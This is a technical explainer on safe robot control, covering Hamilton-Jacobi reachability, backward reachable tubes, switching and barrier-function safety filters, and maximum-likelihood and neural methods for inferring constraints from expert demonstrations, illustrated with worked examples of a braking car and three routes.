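# Safe robot control with learned constraints: reachability analysis and inverse reinforcement learning

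## Failure sets, reachable tubes and safety filters

Safe robot control is the study of how to keep a robot out of unacceptable states, such as a collision, a fall or a rollover. In a common design, a nominal controller pursues the task, and a separate safety filter checks each action it proposes and replaces or corrects any that would lead to a failure. The nominal controller can be anything from a hand-tuned steering law to a large neural network, because the filter does not depend on how it works. The filter needs a model of how the robot moves and a definition of which states count as failures.

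Some constraints are easy to write as a formula. "Do not touch the wall" means that the robot's distance from the wall must stay above zero. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) gives a harder example, an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) mentions tailgating, which most drivers recognize but few could define as exact combinations of gap, speed and traffic. A competent driver avoids both without writing down a rule. Researchers therefore try to recover such constraints from people's demonstrations, interventions or labels, and then enforce them with control methods designed for constraints specified by an engineer.

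### States that have failed and states that will

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the basic difficulty of safety-critical control as the fact that an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car heading straight for a wall has failed when its distance x from the wall reaches zero. If the car is moving at speed v and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Once x falls below that distance, the driver can't prevent the crash.

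A car travelling at 4 m/s needs 2 m to stop if its brakes deliver 4 m/s², and 8 m if they are worn and deliver only 1 m/s². At 5 m from the wall, it can stop in time with good brakes but is certain to crash with worn ones. An observer could not tell from a photograph which brakes the car has.

The failure set contains the states in which the robot has already failed, which for the car means x at or below zero. The backward reachable tube, or BRT, contains every state from which the robot can no longer prevent failure in the worst case. It includes the failure set and the states in front of the wall where the car is moving too fast to stop. The safe set is everything outside the BRT. From each of its states, some choice of control keeps the robot out of the failure set forever. Changing the brakes moves the edge of the BRT from 2 m to 8 m but leaves the failure set unchanged, because only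 the BRT depends on control authority, meaning how strongly a robot can brake, turn or accelerate.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a standard tutorial, distinguishes a backward reachable set from a backward reachable tube. The set contains the states from which the system can be in the target region at exactly the end of a given period, while the tube contains those from which it can enter the region at any time during the period. If a car would clip a cyclist after one second but be well clear after three, its current state is in the three-second tube but not the three-second set. Safety analysis needs the tube because a collision at any time is a failure. Many authors use "backward reachable set" for both.

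A robot cannot check an infinite future step by step, so control theorists rely on invariance instead, as *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, explains. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, can keep the robot inside it indefinitely. If such a set also avoids the failure set, a robot that starts inside can stay safe for all time, and the filter only has to keep the next step inside the set. It is easy to find some set of this kind but hard to find the largest one, which is the complement of the BRT.

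### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the main method for computing the BRT exactly. It starts from a margin function h(s), which is positive when the state s is outside the failure set and zero or negative when s is inside. The margin is usually the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin along the trajectory from s that best avoids the failure set. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) writes V(s) as the maximum, over all control signals, of the minimum of h over time.

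The car's best way to avoid the wall is to brake fully, so V = x − v²/(2a). At 5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, V is 3 m with good brakes, because the car stops with 3 m to spare, and −3 m with worn brakes, because it would need another 3 m to stop. The filter can use the sign of V to check whether the state is safe and its size to measure by how much.

Real robots also meet wind, slippery floors, errors in the model and other agents. Reachability analysis treats all of these as a disturbance that may take any value within stated bounds, and finds the worst-case outcome. This makes the problem a game between two players, where one picks the control to keep the robot away from the failure set and the other picks the disturbance to push it in. As Hsu and colleagues recount, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Isaacs also showed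 how to replace a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, with a number, such as how close the pursuer gets. The function V gives this number when both players play as well as they can.

The rules favour the disturbance, which at every instant may respond to the control the robot has just chosen, but not to the robot's future controls. The rule is there because one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to cover it. As Bansal and colleagues point out, nobody believes the wind actually reacts to the pilot. Covering the worst case makes the BRT larger. If a slick patch could reduce the car's braking from 4 m/s² to as little as 3 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance from 4 m/s grows from 2 m to about 2.7 m, and the filter must treat the extra distance as unsafe even when the road is dry.

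In continuous time V solves an equation known as the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. In the form that Qadri and colleagues use, with a now standing for any action, d for the disturbance and f for the robot's dynamics (the rate at which the state changes), it reads:

min{ h(s) − V(s,t),  ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over d of ∇V · f(s,a,d,t) } = 0,  with V(s,0) = h(s).

Time t runs backward from zero, so V(s,t) is the value when |t| seconds remain. The first entry, h(s) − V(s,t), is the current margin minus the worst margin over the remaining time. It is never negative, because the smallest margin on a trajectory cannot exceed the margin at its start, and it is zero when the present moment is the worst one. The second entry is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves while both players choose optimally. It is zero when the worst moment still lies ahead, because moving toward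 that moment does not change the margin there. Setting the minimum of the two entries to zero means that at least one of them is zero in every state. When no time remains, only the current margin matters, so V(s,0) = h(s). As |t| grows, V stops changing and becomes the infinite-horizon value V(s).

The discrete version is easier to read. If f(s,a) now means the state one step after taking action a in state s, and the disturbance is left aside,

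V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }.

With the best available action, the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin from the next state. With a disturbance, the second term becomes the maximum over actions a of the minimum over disturbances d.

The car with good brakes, now 1.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, illustrates the recursion. Braking fully for half a second brings it to the wall at 2 m/s. Another half second would leave it at rest 0.5 m past the wall. Working backward, the last state has V = −0.5, the state at the wall has V = min{0, −0.5} = −0.5, and the starting state has V = min{1.5, −0.5} = −0.5. The formula x − v²/(2a) gives the same answer. A computer starts with V = h everywhere and applies the recursion repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each sweep propagates failure one step further back from the obstacle.

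Under the usual theorem, states with V ≤ 0 are unsafe and those with V > 0 are safe. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the case V = 0 requires a convexity condition that the canonical statement omits. For any state and action, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, with no gaps. In the paper's counterexample, the obstacle is a single point and the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but never in between. The disturbance can bring the system arbitrarily close to the point, so V is zero, yet the controller can always avoid hitting it. Hirsch and colleagues regard this as no immediate concern for practitioners, and a filter with any safety buffer is unaffected. Differences in notation are more likely to cause mistakes in practice. Some authors flip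 the sign so that positive values mean danger, and Choi and colleagues use "Avoid BRT" for the set of safe states, the opposite of its more common meaning.

### What the computation costs

The standard solvers store V on a grid covering the state space. With 200 points per dimension, the grid has 8 million cells for three state variables, such as the position and heading of a simple car, and 6.4 × 10^13 cells for six. At four bytes per cell, the first grid takes 32 megabytes and the second 256 terabytes. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general nonlinear systems at about six continuous state variables, but a walking robot has dozens.

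Below that limit, faster hardware has made it possible to recompute the BRT while the robot is operating. Engineers used to compute it once, over minutes or hours, and have the robot look up the result, which becomes outdated if the obstacles or the dynamics change. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, built a solver that recomputes a three-dimensional tube 112 times a second on a single workstation graphics card, using a grid with 51 points per dimension. A four-dimensional tube takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension. Refining that grid to 51 points, or 6.8 million cells, raises the time to 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for most inner control loops. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants". Above four dimensions, they still recommend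 splitting the system into smaller parts or learning an approximation. Splitting works when the dynamics allow it. Bansal and colleagues report reachable sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables, assembled from lower-dimensional pieces.

Learning-based methods replace the grid with a neural network that takes a state and estimates V. DeepReach trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. Another approach uses reinforcement learning to improve the network's estimates from recorded or simulated experience, but it needs a modified recursion because the original has false solutions. For example, if every state has the same value, lower than any margin h, the minimum on the right-hand side returns that value and the equation holds everywhere. Fisac and colleagues fixed this by introducing a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as described in *λ-Reachability*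 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). With negative values marking failure, the recursion becomes V(s) = (1−γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), V(next state)}. The added share of h(s) pulls every estimate toward the real margins, so repeated updates converge on a single answer, which approaches the true V as γ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues look several steps ahead in each update and apply their method to a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, far too many for a grid. They learn the value for one given walking policy, so a negative value means that this policy will fail, though another policy might still recover.

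All of these methods lose the guarantee. On a grid, numerical error shrinks as the cells get smaller, but a trained network has matched the equation only at the states it sampled. Nothing bounds its error between them, so a state with a positive estimate may lie inside the BRT. Hsu and colleagues state that filters built on such networks have no guarantees, apart from statistical ones that hold when the robot's deployment resembles its training. They suggest using the network only to propose an emergency manoeuvre, which a separate calculation then checks at run time.

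### Switching filters and barrier filters

A safety filter combines a monitor, which checks each proposed action, with a rule for intervening. Given V, the simplest design is a switch. For each action the nominal controller proposes, the filter predicts the next state under the worst disturbance. If V is zero or more at that state, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the action of a backup policy that keeps V as large as possible. With the true V, this is the least restrictive safety filter possible, because it overrides only actions that would take the robot out of the safe set at the next step.

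The filter also intervenes abruptly. If the car has good brakes and approaches the wall at 4 m/s, the filter does nothing until the car is 2 m away, then applies full braking. If the nominal controller keeps pushing toward the boundary, the filter rapidly alternates between allowing its commands and overriding them, which control engineers call chatter.

A control barrier function, or CBF, gives a smoother intervention. It is a function B(s) that is zero or more on a safe set and negative outside it, with a limit on how fast it may fall. Yang and Sibai use the standard definition for systems whose velocity is a linear function of the action plus a fixed term, ṡ = f(s) + g(s)u, where u is the action. At every state some permitted u must satisfy

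∇B(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate of change of B. The function α is increasing and passes through zero, so the condition lets B fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all when it reaches zero. A standard theorem says that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the condition keeps the robot in the region where B is non-negative, provided that the gradient of B does not vanish on the edge. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each instant:

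minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the permitted actions u, subject to the condition above,

where u_nom is the nominal action. Because the condition is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough for a control loop. If the nominal action already satisfies the condition, the program returns it untouched. Otherwise it returns the closest action that does.

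The braking car's value function, B = x − v²/8 for brakes of 4 m/s², already works as a barrier. If the action u is acceleration (negative for braking) and α(B) = B, the condition becomes u ≤ 4(B/v − 1). At 4 m/s, the two filters behave as follows.

| Distance to wall | B | Highest acceleration under the CBF filter | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | +4 m/s² | no intervention |
| 6 m | 4 m | 0 (may hold speed) | no intervention |
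| 4 m | 2 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) | no intervention |
| 2 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) | full braking |

The barrier filter starts slowing the car earlier and ends at the same place. The choice of α sets how early. With α(B) = 2B, the car may hold its speed until it is 4 m from the wall. A gentle α makes the ride comfortable but also restricts many safe actions.

The distance x to a failure set is in general not a barrier function, even though the constraint is about x. With x as the barrier, the condition becomes −v + x ≥ 0, which does not contain the acceleration. At 3 m and 4 m/s the condition fails, and no action can satisfy it at that moment, although a car with good brakes could still stop with a metre to spare. A barrier has to account for speed and braking, as the BRT does. Hsu and colleagues note that V, wherever it is smooth enough, is a valid CBF for the largest safe set.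 When V is too hard to compute, designers look for some other B, usually one with a smaller safe set, but there is no general method for finding one. Neural networks can learn a B from labelled states, with the same loss of guarantees as before.

Some filters keep a backup policy and simulate it before allowing each action, so they need neither V nor B. For instance, a robot in an unmapped building can reject any action after which it could no longer brake to a stop within the space it has already seen. This keeps the robot safe as long as the space mapped as free is actually free and the obstacles don't move, and it requires predicting only a few seconds of braking. How much the filter restricts the robot depends on the backup policy. One that swerves as well as brakes would permit higher speeds. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such designs (Backup CBF, model predictive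 shielding and gatekeeper) and compares them by the set of states in which each stays inactive.

All of these designs assume that the filter has an accurate estimate of where the robot is. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs beyond correct mathematics, including recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Even a short delay in the state estimate matters, because at 4 m/s an estimate that is a tenth of a second old misplaces the car by 40 cm, a fifth of its stopping distance.

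### Violation rate, task success and conservatism

Experiments on safety filters usually report the violation rate and task success. The violation rate is the share of test runs in which the robot enters the failure set, and task success is the share in which it completes its task. Both are needed because a filter can prevent violations by stopping the robot from moving. In a static room, the set of all positions where the robot stands still without touching anything is controlled-invariant and avoids the failure set, so it meets the formal definition of a safe set. A filter that holds the robot there would produce no violations and no successes. Hsu and colleagues observe that some customers would return such a robot. They also recall two less extreme cases. Some robots froze in crowds because every path might in principle end in a collision, and early self-driving prototypes took the off-ramp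 when they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic.

A safety method is conservative when it rules out states or actions that are in fact safe. This can happen because the assumed disturbance is larger than any the robot will meet, the computed safe set is smaller than the true one, α is too small, or the failure set is too large. An overly large failure set is a particular risk when the set is learned from data.

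A BRT that is too large affects different metrics from one that is too small. Suppose an engineer computes the BRT for brakes of 1 m/s² and installs the filter on a car with brakes of 4 m/s². At a distance x from the wall, the filter permits a speed of √(2ax), which is half the speed the car could safely drive. The violation rate stays at zero, and the loss appears only in tasks with a deadline. If the engineer instead computes the BRT for 4 m/s² and installs the filter on a car with brakes of 1 m/s², the filter lets the car reach 4 m/s at 2 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s even under full braking.

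If researchers know the true safe set, they can measure a filter's conservatism directly by counting the safe states or actions it refuses. They can compute this set for toy problems but usually not for real robots, so there they measure lost task success instead. This is a less reliable measure. A filter may refuse large safe regions without reducing task success because the test tasks never visit them. Task success may also drop even when every override is justified, because the nominal controller performs poorly when overridden.

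### Inferring the constraint

The methods above assume that h, and therefore the failure set, is given. When nobody can write h down, two related methods learn from behaviour instead. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its actions. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) infers the constraint that the agent obeys, usually with its reward already known. Qadri and colleagues describe the evidence in ICL as the highly rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but did not. For example, if a driver in a hurry goes around a slope when the direct route would have saved a minute, that is some evidence that the slope is dangerous, at least in that vehicle.

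## From inverse reinforcement learning to maximum-likelihood constraint inference

An observer can treat a driver's detour as evidence of a constraint only if they can predict what the driver would otherwise have done. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) supplies that prediction. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces the field to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objectives a given control law is optimal for. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the same question for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward for every step. An IRL algorithm takes the process without its reward, along with an expert's policy or recorded trajectories, and searches for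 a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

Too many rewards pass this test. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is equally good, so a zero reward fits any expert. Researchers have narrowed the choice in several ways, and constraint inference builds on the one that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the principle of maximum entropy. Their model matches the expert's averages, such as the distance covered or the number of steps on grass, and is otherwise as random as possible. When every action has a predictable result, this gives a trajectory ξ the probability

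P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,  where Z is the sum of exp(R(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′.

R(ξ) is the total reward along ξ, and dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The expert in this model usually does well but sometimes makes mistakes, and the scale of R determines how often. Multiplying all rewards by a large number makes the expert nearly optimal, while multiplying them by zero makes the expert act at random.

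### Fixed reward, unknown constraint

Scobee and Sastry keep this model but take the reward and the dynamics as given, and infer which forbidden states, actions or features of the environment would best explain the demonstrations. In one of their examples, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of one particular car might never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. The method would infer both limits as constraints, but it couldn't tell from the recordings which one was due to the law and which to the engine.

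The reward can be generic, such as negative travel time, or learned with ordinary IRL from demonstrations given before the constraint existed.

If C is a set of forbidden states, the constrained model is

P_C(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z_C if ξ stays out of C, and 0 otherwise,

where Z_C adds up exp(R) over only those trajectories that stay out of C. For N independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N, none of which enters C, the likelihood is

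(1 / Z_C)^N × exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)).

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, conclude from this formula that the most likely constraint is the set with the smallest Z_C among those that no demonstration enters. A set has likelihood zero if any demonstration enters it. For the other sets, the reward of the demonstrations is fixed, so the likelihood depends only on Z_C and is highest when Z_C is smallest.

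If Φ is the probability that a trajectory from the unconstrained model enters C, then Z_C = Z(1 − Φ), so the set with the largest Φ has the smallest Z_C. The best explanation is therefore the set of states that the unconstrained model is most likely to enter but the expert never entered. One forward simulation of that model gives Φ for all single-state candidates.

Forbidding a state can also leave other states with no permitted action. Scobee and Sastry forbid every action that leads to such a state, and repeat this until nothing changes. The procedure closely resembles the backward sweeps that compute a BRT. Because of it, forbidding an obstacle has the same effect on Z as forbidding both the obstacle and every state from which a collision is certain, if the trajectories are long enough for the collision to happen. The two constraints then have the same likelihood. Qadri and colleagues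 later proved that the inferred set is a BRT.

### A worked example with three routes

Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and an expert always takes the second.

| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.203 | 0.24 |
| third | 0.185 | 0.27 |
| first | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| first and third | 0.050 | 1 |

Without a constraint, the model assigns a probability of about two thirds to the expert choosing the first route. The probability of ten demonstrations in a row taking the second route would then be below one in a million. If the first route is forbidden, this probability rises to about 4%, so the demonstrations are strong evidence for this constraint.

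Forbidding the third route as well raises the probability to 1, although an expert who could take the second route had no reason to use the third. In any environment, forbidding another state that no demonstration visits can only lower Z, so the unrestricted optimum forbids everything the expert did not do. A robot that obeyed such a constraint could only retrace the demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to prevent this. An engineer can limit the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, such as the one McPherson and colleagues built in 2018 by using reachability theory to calculate a family of likely unsafe sets. Another option is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the forbidden set, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective in this form. Trying every combination of states quickly becomes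 impossible, so Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time. Their greedy algorithm picks the candidate that rules out the most remaining probability without ruling out a demonstration, and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. After two steps, it is guaranteed to have ruled out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would have, and for longer sequences the guarantee is at least 63%.

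Scobee and Sastry measure improvement by the fall in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far predicted behaviour is from observed behaviour. Unlike the likelihood, the divergence does not shrink just because there are more demonstrations. In the three-route example, it falls from 1.41 to 0.31 when the first route is forbidden, and to 0 when the third is forbidden too. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the algorithm in time to leave the third route allowed. With the threshold of 0.1 that they chose for their experiments, the algorithm would forbid that route as well.

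The threshold only partly explains the error. With the first route closed, the model predicts that the expert will take the third by mistake 27% of the time, so its absence from a long record is surprising. Tripling all the rewards, which models a more careful expert, lowers the expected share to 5%, and a threshold of 0.1 then leaves the third route open. An observer who underestimates the expert's skill will infer constraints that do not exist.

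### Simulated agents and human walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated agents walked from one bottom corner to the other and tried to keep the path short. From 100 demonstrations, it correctly identified a forbidden type of terrain, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the opposite corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the observed behaviour closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

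They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, and divided the floor into cells one foot square. They learned the reward by applying IRL to people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It left some of the obstacle's cells unmarked, though the marked cells made those unlikely to be visited, and it marked three cells by mistake. A lower threshold might have filled in the obstacle but caused more such mistakes.

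The likelihood formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. It also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, since a single walker who stepped on the obstacle would remove that cell from the candidates. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) relaxes this second requirement by inferring limits that the expert satisfies on average across episodes. Such limits are better suited to fuel use or discomfort than to collisions.

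### A pendulum with 100 candidate constraints

Stocking and colleagues adapted the method from cell-to-cell movement to the continuous motion of robots and tested it on a simulated pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular velocity. The demonstrator had to bring the pendulum from a start state to a goal state in exactly five seconds, using as little torque as possible and avoiding one forbidden region. The candidate constraints were the cells of a 10-by-10 grid over angle and angular velocity. They ran the experiment for two different choices of the true constraint.

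A solver converts the pendulum's physics into a table. For each cell and each of nine torque levels, it simulates the pendulum from the centre of the cell for a fixed time step and records where the pendulum ends up. It also records every candidate region the pendulum crosses on the way, because otherwise the simulated agent could jump over a forbidden cell between time steps.

Stocking and colleagues used reachability analysis to generate the demonstrations. No expert could give a valid demonstration from inside the BRT of the forbidden cell, so they computed this BRT from a Hamilton-Jacobi equation and drew start and goal states only from outside it. They also used it as a switching filter while generating the demonstrations. They sampled 100 pairs of start and goal states for each constraint, but some goals were too far to reach in five seconds, which left 65 demonstrations. They used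 the BRT only to produce realistic data, and not for inference, because computing it requires knowing the true constraint.

After nine demonstrations, the true cell ranked among the five most likely of the 100 candidates. The result held for tables with between 100 and 1,600 states, as long as the time step was suitable. On the coarsest table, a step of 0.2 seconds gave poor results because the pendulum often didn't have time to leave its cell, so it appeared to be standing still. With 400 states or more, the time step mattered little. Finer tables reproduced the physics more accurately but did not improve the inference much.

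A place in the top five is useful to someone looking for the cause of odd behaviour. It is less useful to a safety filter, which would have to forbid four safe cells to be sure of including the unsafe one. Stocking and colleagues offer a confidence estimate for the simple case with at most one constraint. If p is the prior probability that a candidate is a real constraint, and N demonstrations have avoided it, Bayes' rule gives

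P(real | N) = p / (p + (1 − Φ)^N (1 − p)).

(The minus sign in the paper's denominator is a misprint.) For p = 1% and a cell that 30% of unconstrained trajectories would cross, nine demonstrations raise the probability to 20%, and 20 demonstrations raise it to 93%. For a cell that only 2% would cross, all 65 demonstrations raise it to less than 4%, so constraints on cells that unconstrained trajectories rarely cross are almost impossible to confirm.

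The intended application is medical. People with lower back pain may avoid certain postures when they stand up from a chair, and the avoided postures could help to locate the problem. Stocking and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of that movement, a variable-length pendulum with four state variables. With five simulated demonstrations, the two most likely cells closely matched the true forbidden region, even though that region did not line up with the grid. The computation took about five minutes on one processor core.

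### Cheaper paths that the expert did not take

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), published a year before Scobee and Sastry's work, approaches the problem with logic instead of probability. If the expert is optimal, every lower-cost trajectory that the dynamics and the known constraints allow must violate the unknown constraint. In the three-route example, the first route must therefore be unsafe. The third has a higher cost than the demonstration, so the method draws no conclusion about it and avoids inferring the false constraint.

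Listing all cheaper trajectories is impossible in continuous space, so Chou and colleagues sample them. The sampler starts from a known trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the expert's, and repeats. An integer program then assigns each cell of a grid the value 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), under two rules:

- the values along every demonstration add up to 0;
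- the values along every cheaper sampled trajectory add up to at least 1.

The second rule is weak for long trajectories because any of their cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues learn more from each sample by changing only a short stretch of the demonstration. If changing a single point lowers the path's cost, the new point must be unsafe.

Many assignments usually satisfy both rules. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, the program marks each cell safe in turn and checks whether a solution still exists. On a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, there are 2^25, or about 33 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduces them to three. No further demonstration could distinguish those three, because no task has a lower-cost path through only one of the two uncertain cells.

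Chou and colleagues prove a similar general limit. If the robot moves at most Δx per time step, only states within Δx of the edge of an unsafe region can be proven unsafe. To reach a point deeper inside, a trajectory must first pass through other unsafe points, and any of them could explain why the expert avoided that trajectory. Proving this whole outer layer unsafe would still be enough to keep the robot out. In practice the proven layer has gaps, for instance along a long straight wall, where no shorter path enters the wall at just one point.

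The method tends to miss unsafe states, while maximum likelihood with a low threshold tends to label safe states unsafe. The method also depends heavily on the expert's skill. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 10% higher than necessary, a path whose cost is 5% lower might be safe. For people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated paths with costs more than 10% below the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. They gave the other lower-cost paths a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as their cost approached the demonstration's. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments. Scobee and Sastry object that the method gives no principled way to rank the sets that remain possible.

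### Constraints as neural networks

Both approaches need a list of cells or other candidates, which is impractical for a robot with dozens of state variables. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and replace the list with a neural network. As Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, write it out, the network φ(s,a) gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that action a is safe in state s. The score of a trajectory, φ(ξ), is the product of these values over all its steps. It takes the place of the yes-or-no test for entering C, so that

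P(ξ) = φ(ξ) exp(R(ξ)) / Z_φ.

Z_φ can't be computed by summing over every trajectory of a continuous system, so training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The second updates the network to raise φ along the expert's trajectories and lower it along the policy's. If the policy has found a rewarding shortcut that the expert never uses, φ falls along that shortcut and the next policy must take a different route. The two steps repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

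Papadopoulos and Vouros criticise scoring a trajectory by the product of its per-step safety ratings. A trajectory of 100 steps, each rated 95% safe, scores only 0.6%, so the policy may become very conservative and avoid anything outside the demonstrations. The policy can also become too permissive, because a large enough reward can make a trajectory attractive even if it crosses states that the network rates at around 0.5. Their alternative works step by step, capping the estimated long-term value of an unfamiliar state at roughly that of the nearest demonstrated one. This discourages the agent from leaving familiar states for a high reward but lets it learn how to return.

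### Whether constraints need their own method

Training of this kind solves three nested problems. The learner looks for a cost function c that separates the expert from other policies, a multiplier λ that sets how heavily to charge for c, and the best policy π under that charge:

max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π. The problem is hard to optimise because each part keeps changing while the others adapt to it. Hugessen's article *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* points out that this problem may be harder than the IRL problem that knowing the reward was supposed to simplify.

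Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the multiplier is often unnecessary. All λ does is scale c. If the class of permitted cost functions already contains every positive multiple of each of its members, λc is itself a member, and the learner can search for it directly:

max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

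This is ordinary IRL with part of the reward known in advance. The theorem does not cover networks like Malik and colleagues', whose output is confined between 0 and 1, because doubling an output of 0.8 would exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues use a different output layer and penalise any cost that the network assigns to the expert's states. They also keep separate value estimates for the fixed reward and for the cost, which changes throughout training. The simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of simulated continuous-control tasks.

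In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirm the advantage in training and identify a drawback. They call the simpler approach inverse reward correction because it adds a correction to the known reward. For problems with finitely many states, they prove an upper bound on the number of samples it needs. This bound is smaller than the one for constraint learning by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 10,000, though the ratio of samples needed in practice may differ. Constraint learning uses the extra samples to estimate which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more reward, since only those actions must be assigned a cost.

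A reward correction can fail when the robot moves to a new task. In the three-route example, a correction of −1.01 on the first route lowers its reward to −3.01, just enough to make the second route optimal. A correction of −100 would explain the expert's behavior equally well, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either. If a new task adds a bonus of 0.1 for using the first route, the smaller correction is no longer enough and the robot takes the forbidden route. A constraint would exclude that route whatever the bonus. Yue and colleagues prove more generally that learned costs preserve safety where the critical regions of the two environments overlap, while changes in the reward or the dynamics can cancel a reward correction. Their experiments in several environments agree with the theory.

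Chou and colleagues kept constraints separate for a related reason. If a constraint is just a penalty, an observer cannot tell whether the expert took a detour to avoid the penalty or to collect some other reward.

The two results are compatible, because Hugessen and colleagues compare methods within the environment where the learning takes place, while Yue and colleagues study what happens outside it. Ordinary reward inference is enough to imitate a safe expert on a known task. A safety filter, however, may supervise a nominal controller that pursues a different reward, so it needs a boundary and cannot rely on a penalty. The simpler training method might still provide a boundary. Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping the learned cost positive, partly so that it transfers better, and an engineer could treat all states with a clearly positive cost as forbidden. Neither theorem establishes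 whether the resulting boundary would be accurate.

### Learning from safe data only

In Malik and colleagues' training, the policy explores the forbidden shortcuts before the network learns to exclude them, which is harmless in simulation but not on a real robot. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset avoid this exploration, but the leading one, ICSDICE, still needs recordings of policies that may have violated the constraint.

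Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only the expert's safe recordings. They return to the idea of cheaper untaken paths, but without assuming that the dynamics are known:

1. A neural network learns the dynamics from the expert's recordings.
2. The program takes short stretches of the recordings, adds random noise to the expert's actions, and simulates the results with the learned dynamics.
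3. It compares each altered stretch with the original, counting both the reward along the way and the estimated value of the state at the end.
4. If the altered stretch comes out ahead, the program labels it as probably unsafe and trains the constraint network on it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the label is correct if the expert is optimal and the dynamics and values are exact. If an altered stretch beat the original without breaking the constraint, the expert could have followed it and continued safely from its end for a higher total, so the expert would not have been optimal. With learned dynamics and values, the argument holds only approximately. A second part of the training uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that describe a constrained optimum. They imply that where the expert could gain reward by moving slightly, a constraint must be preventing that move.

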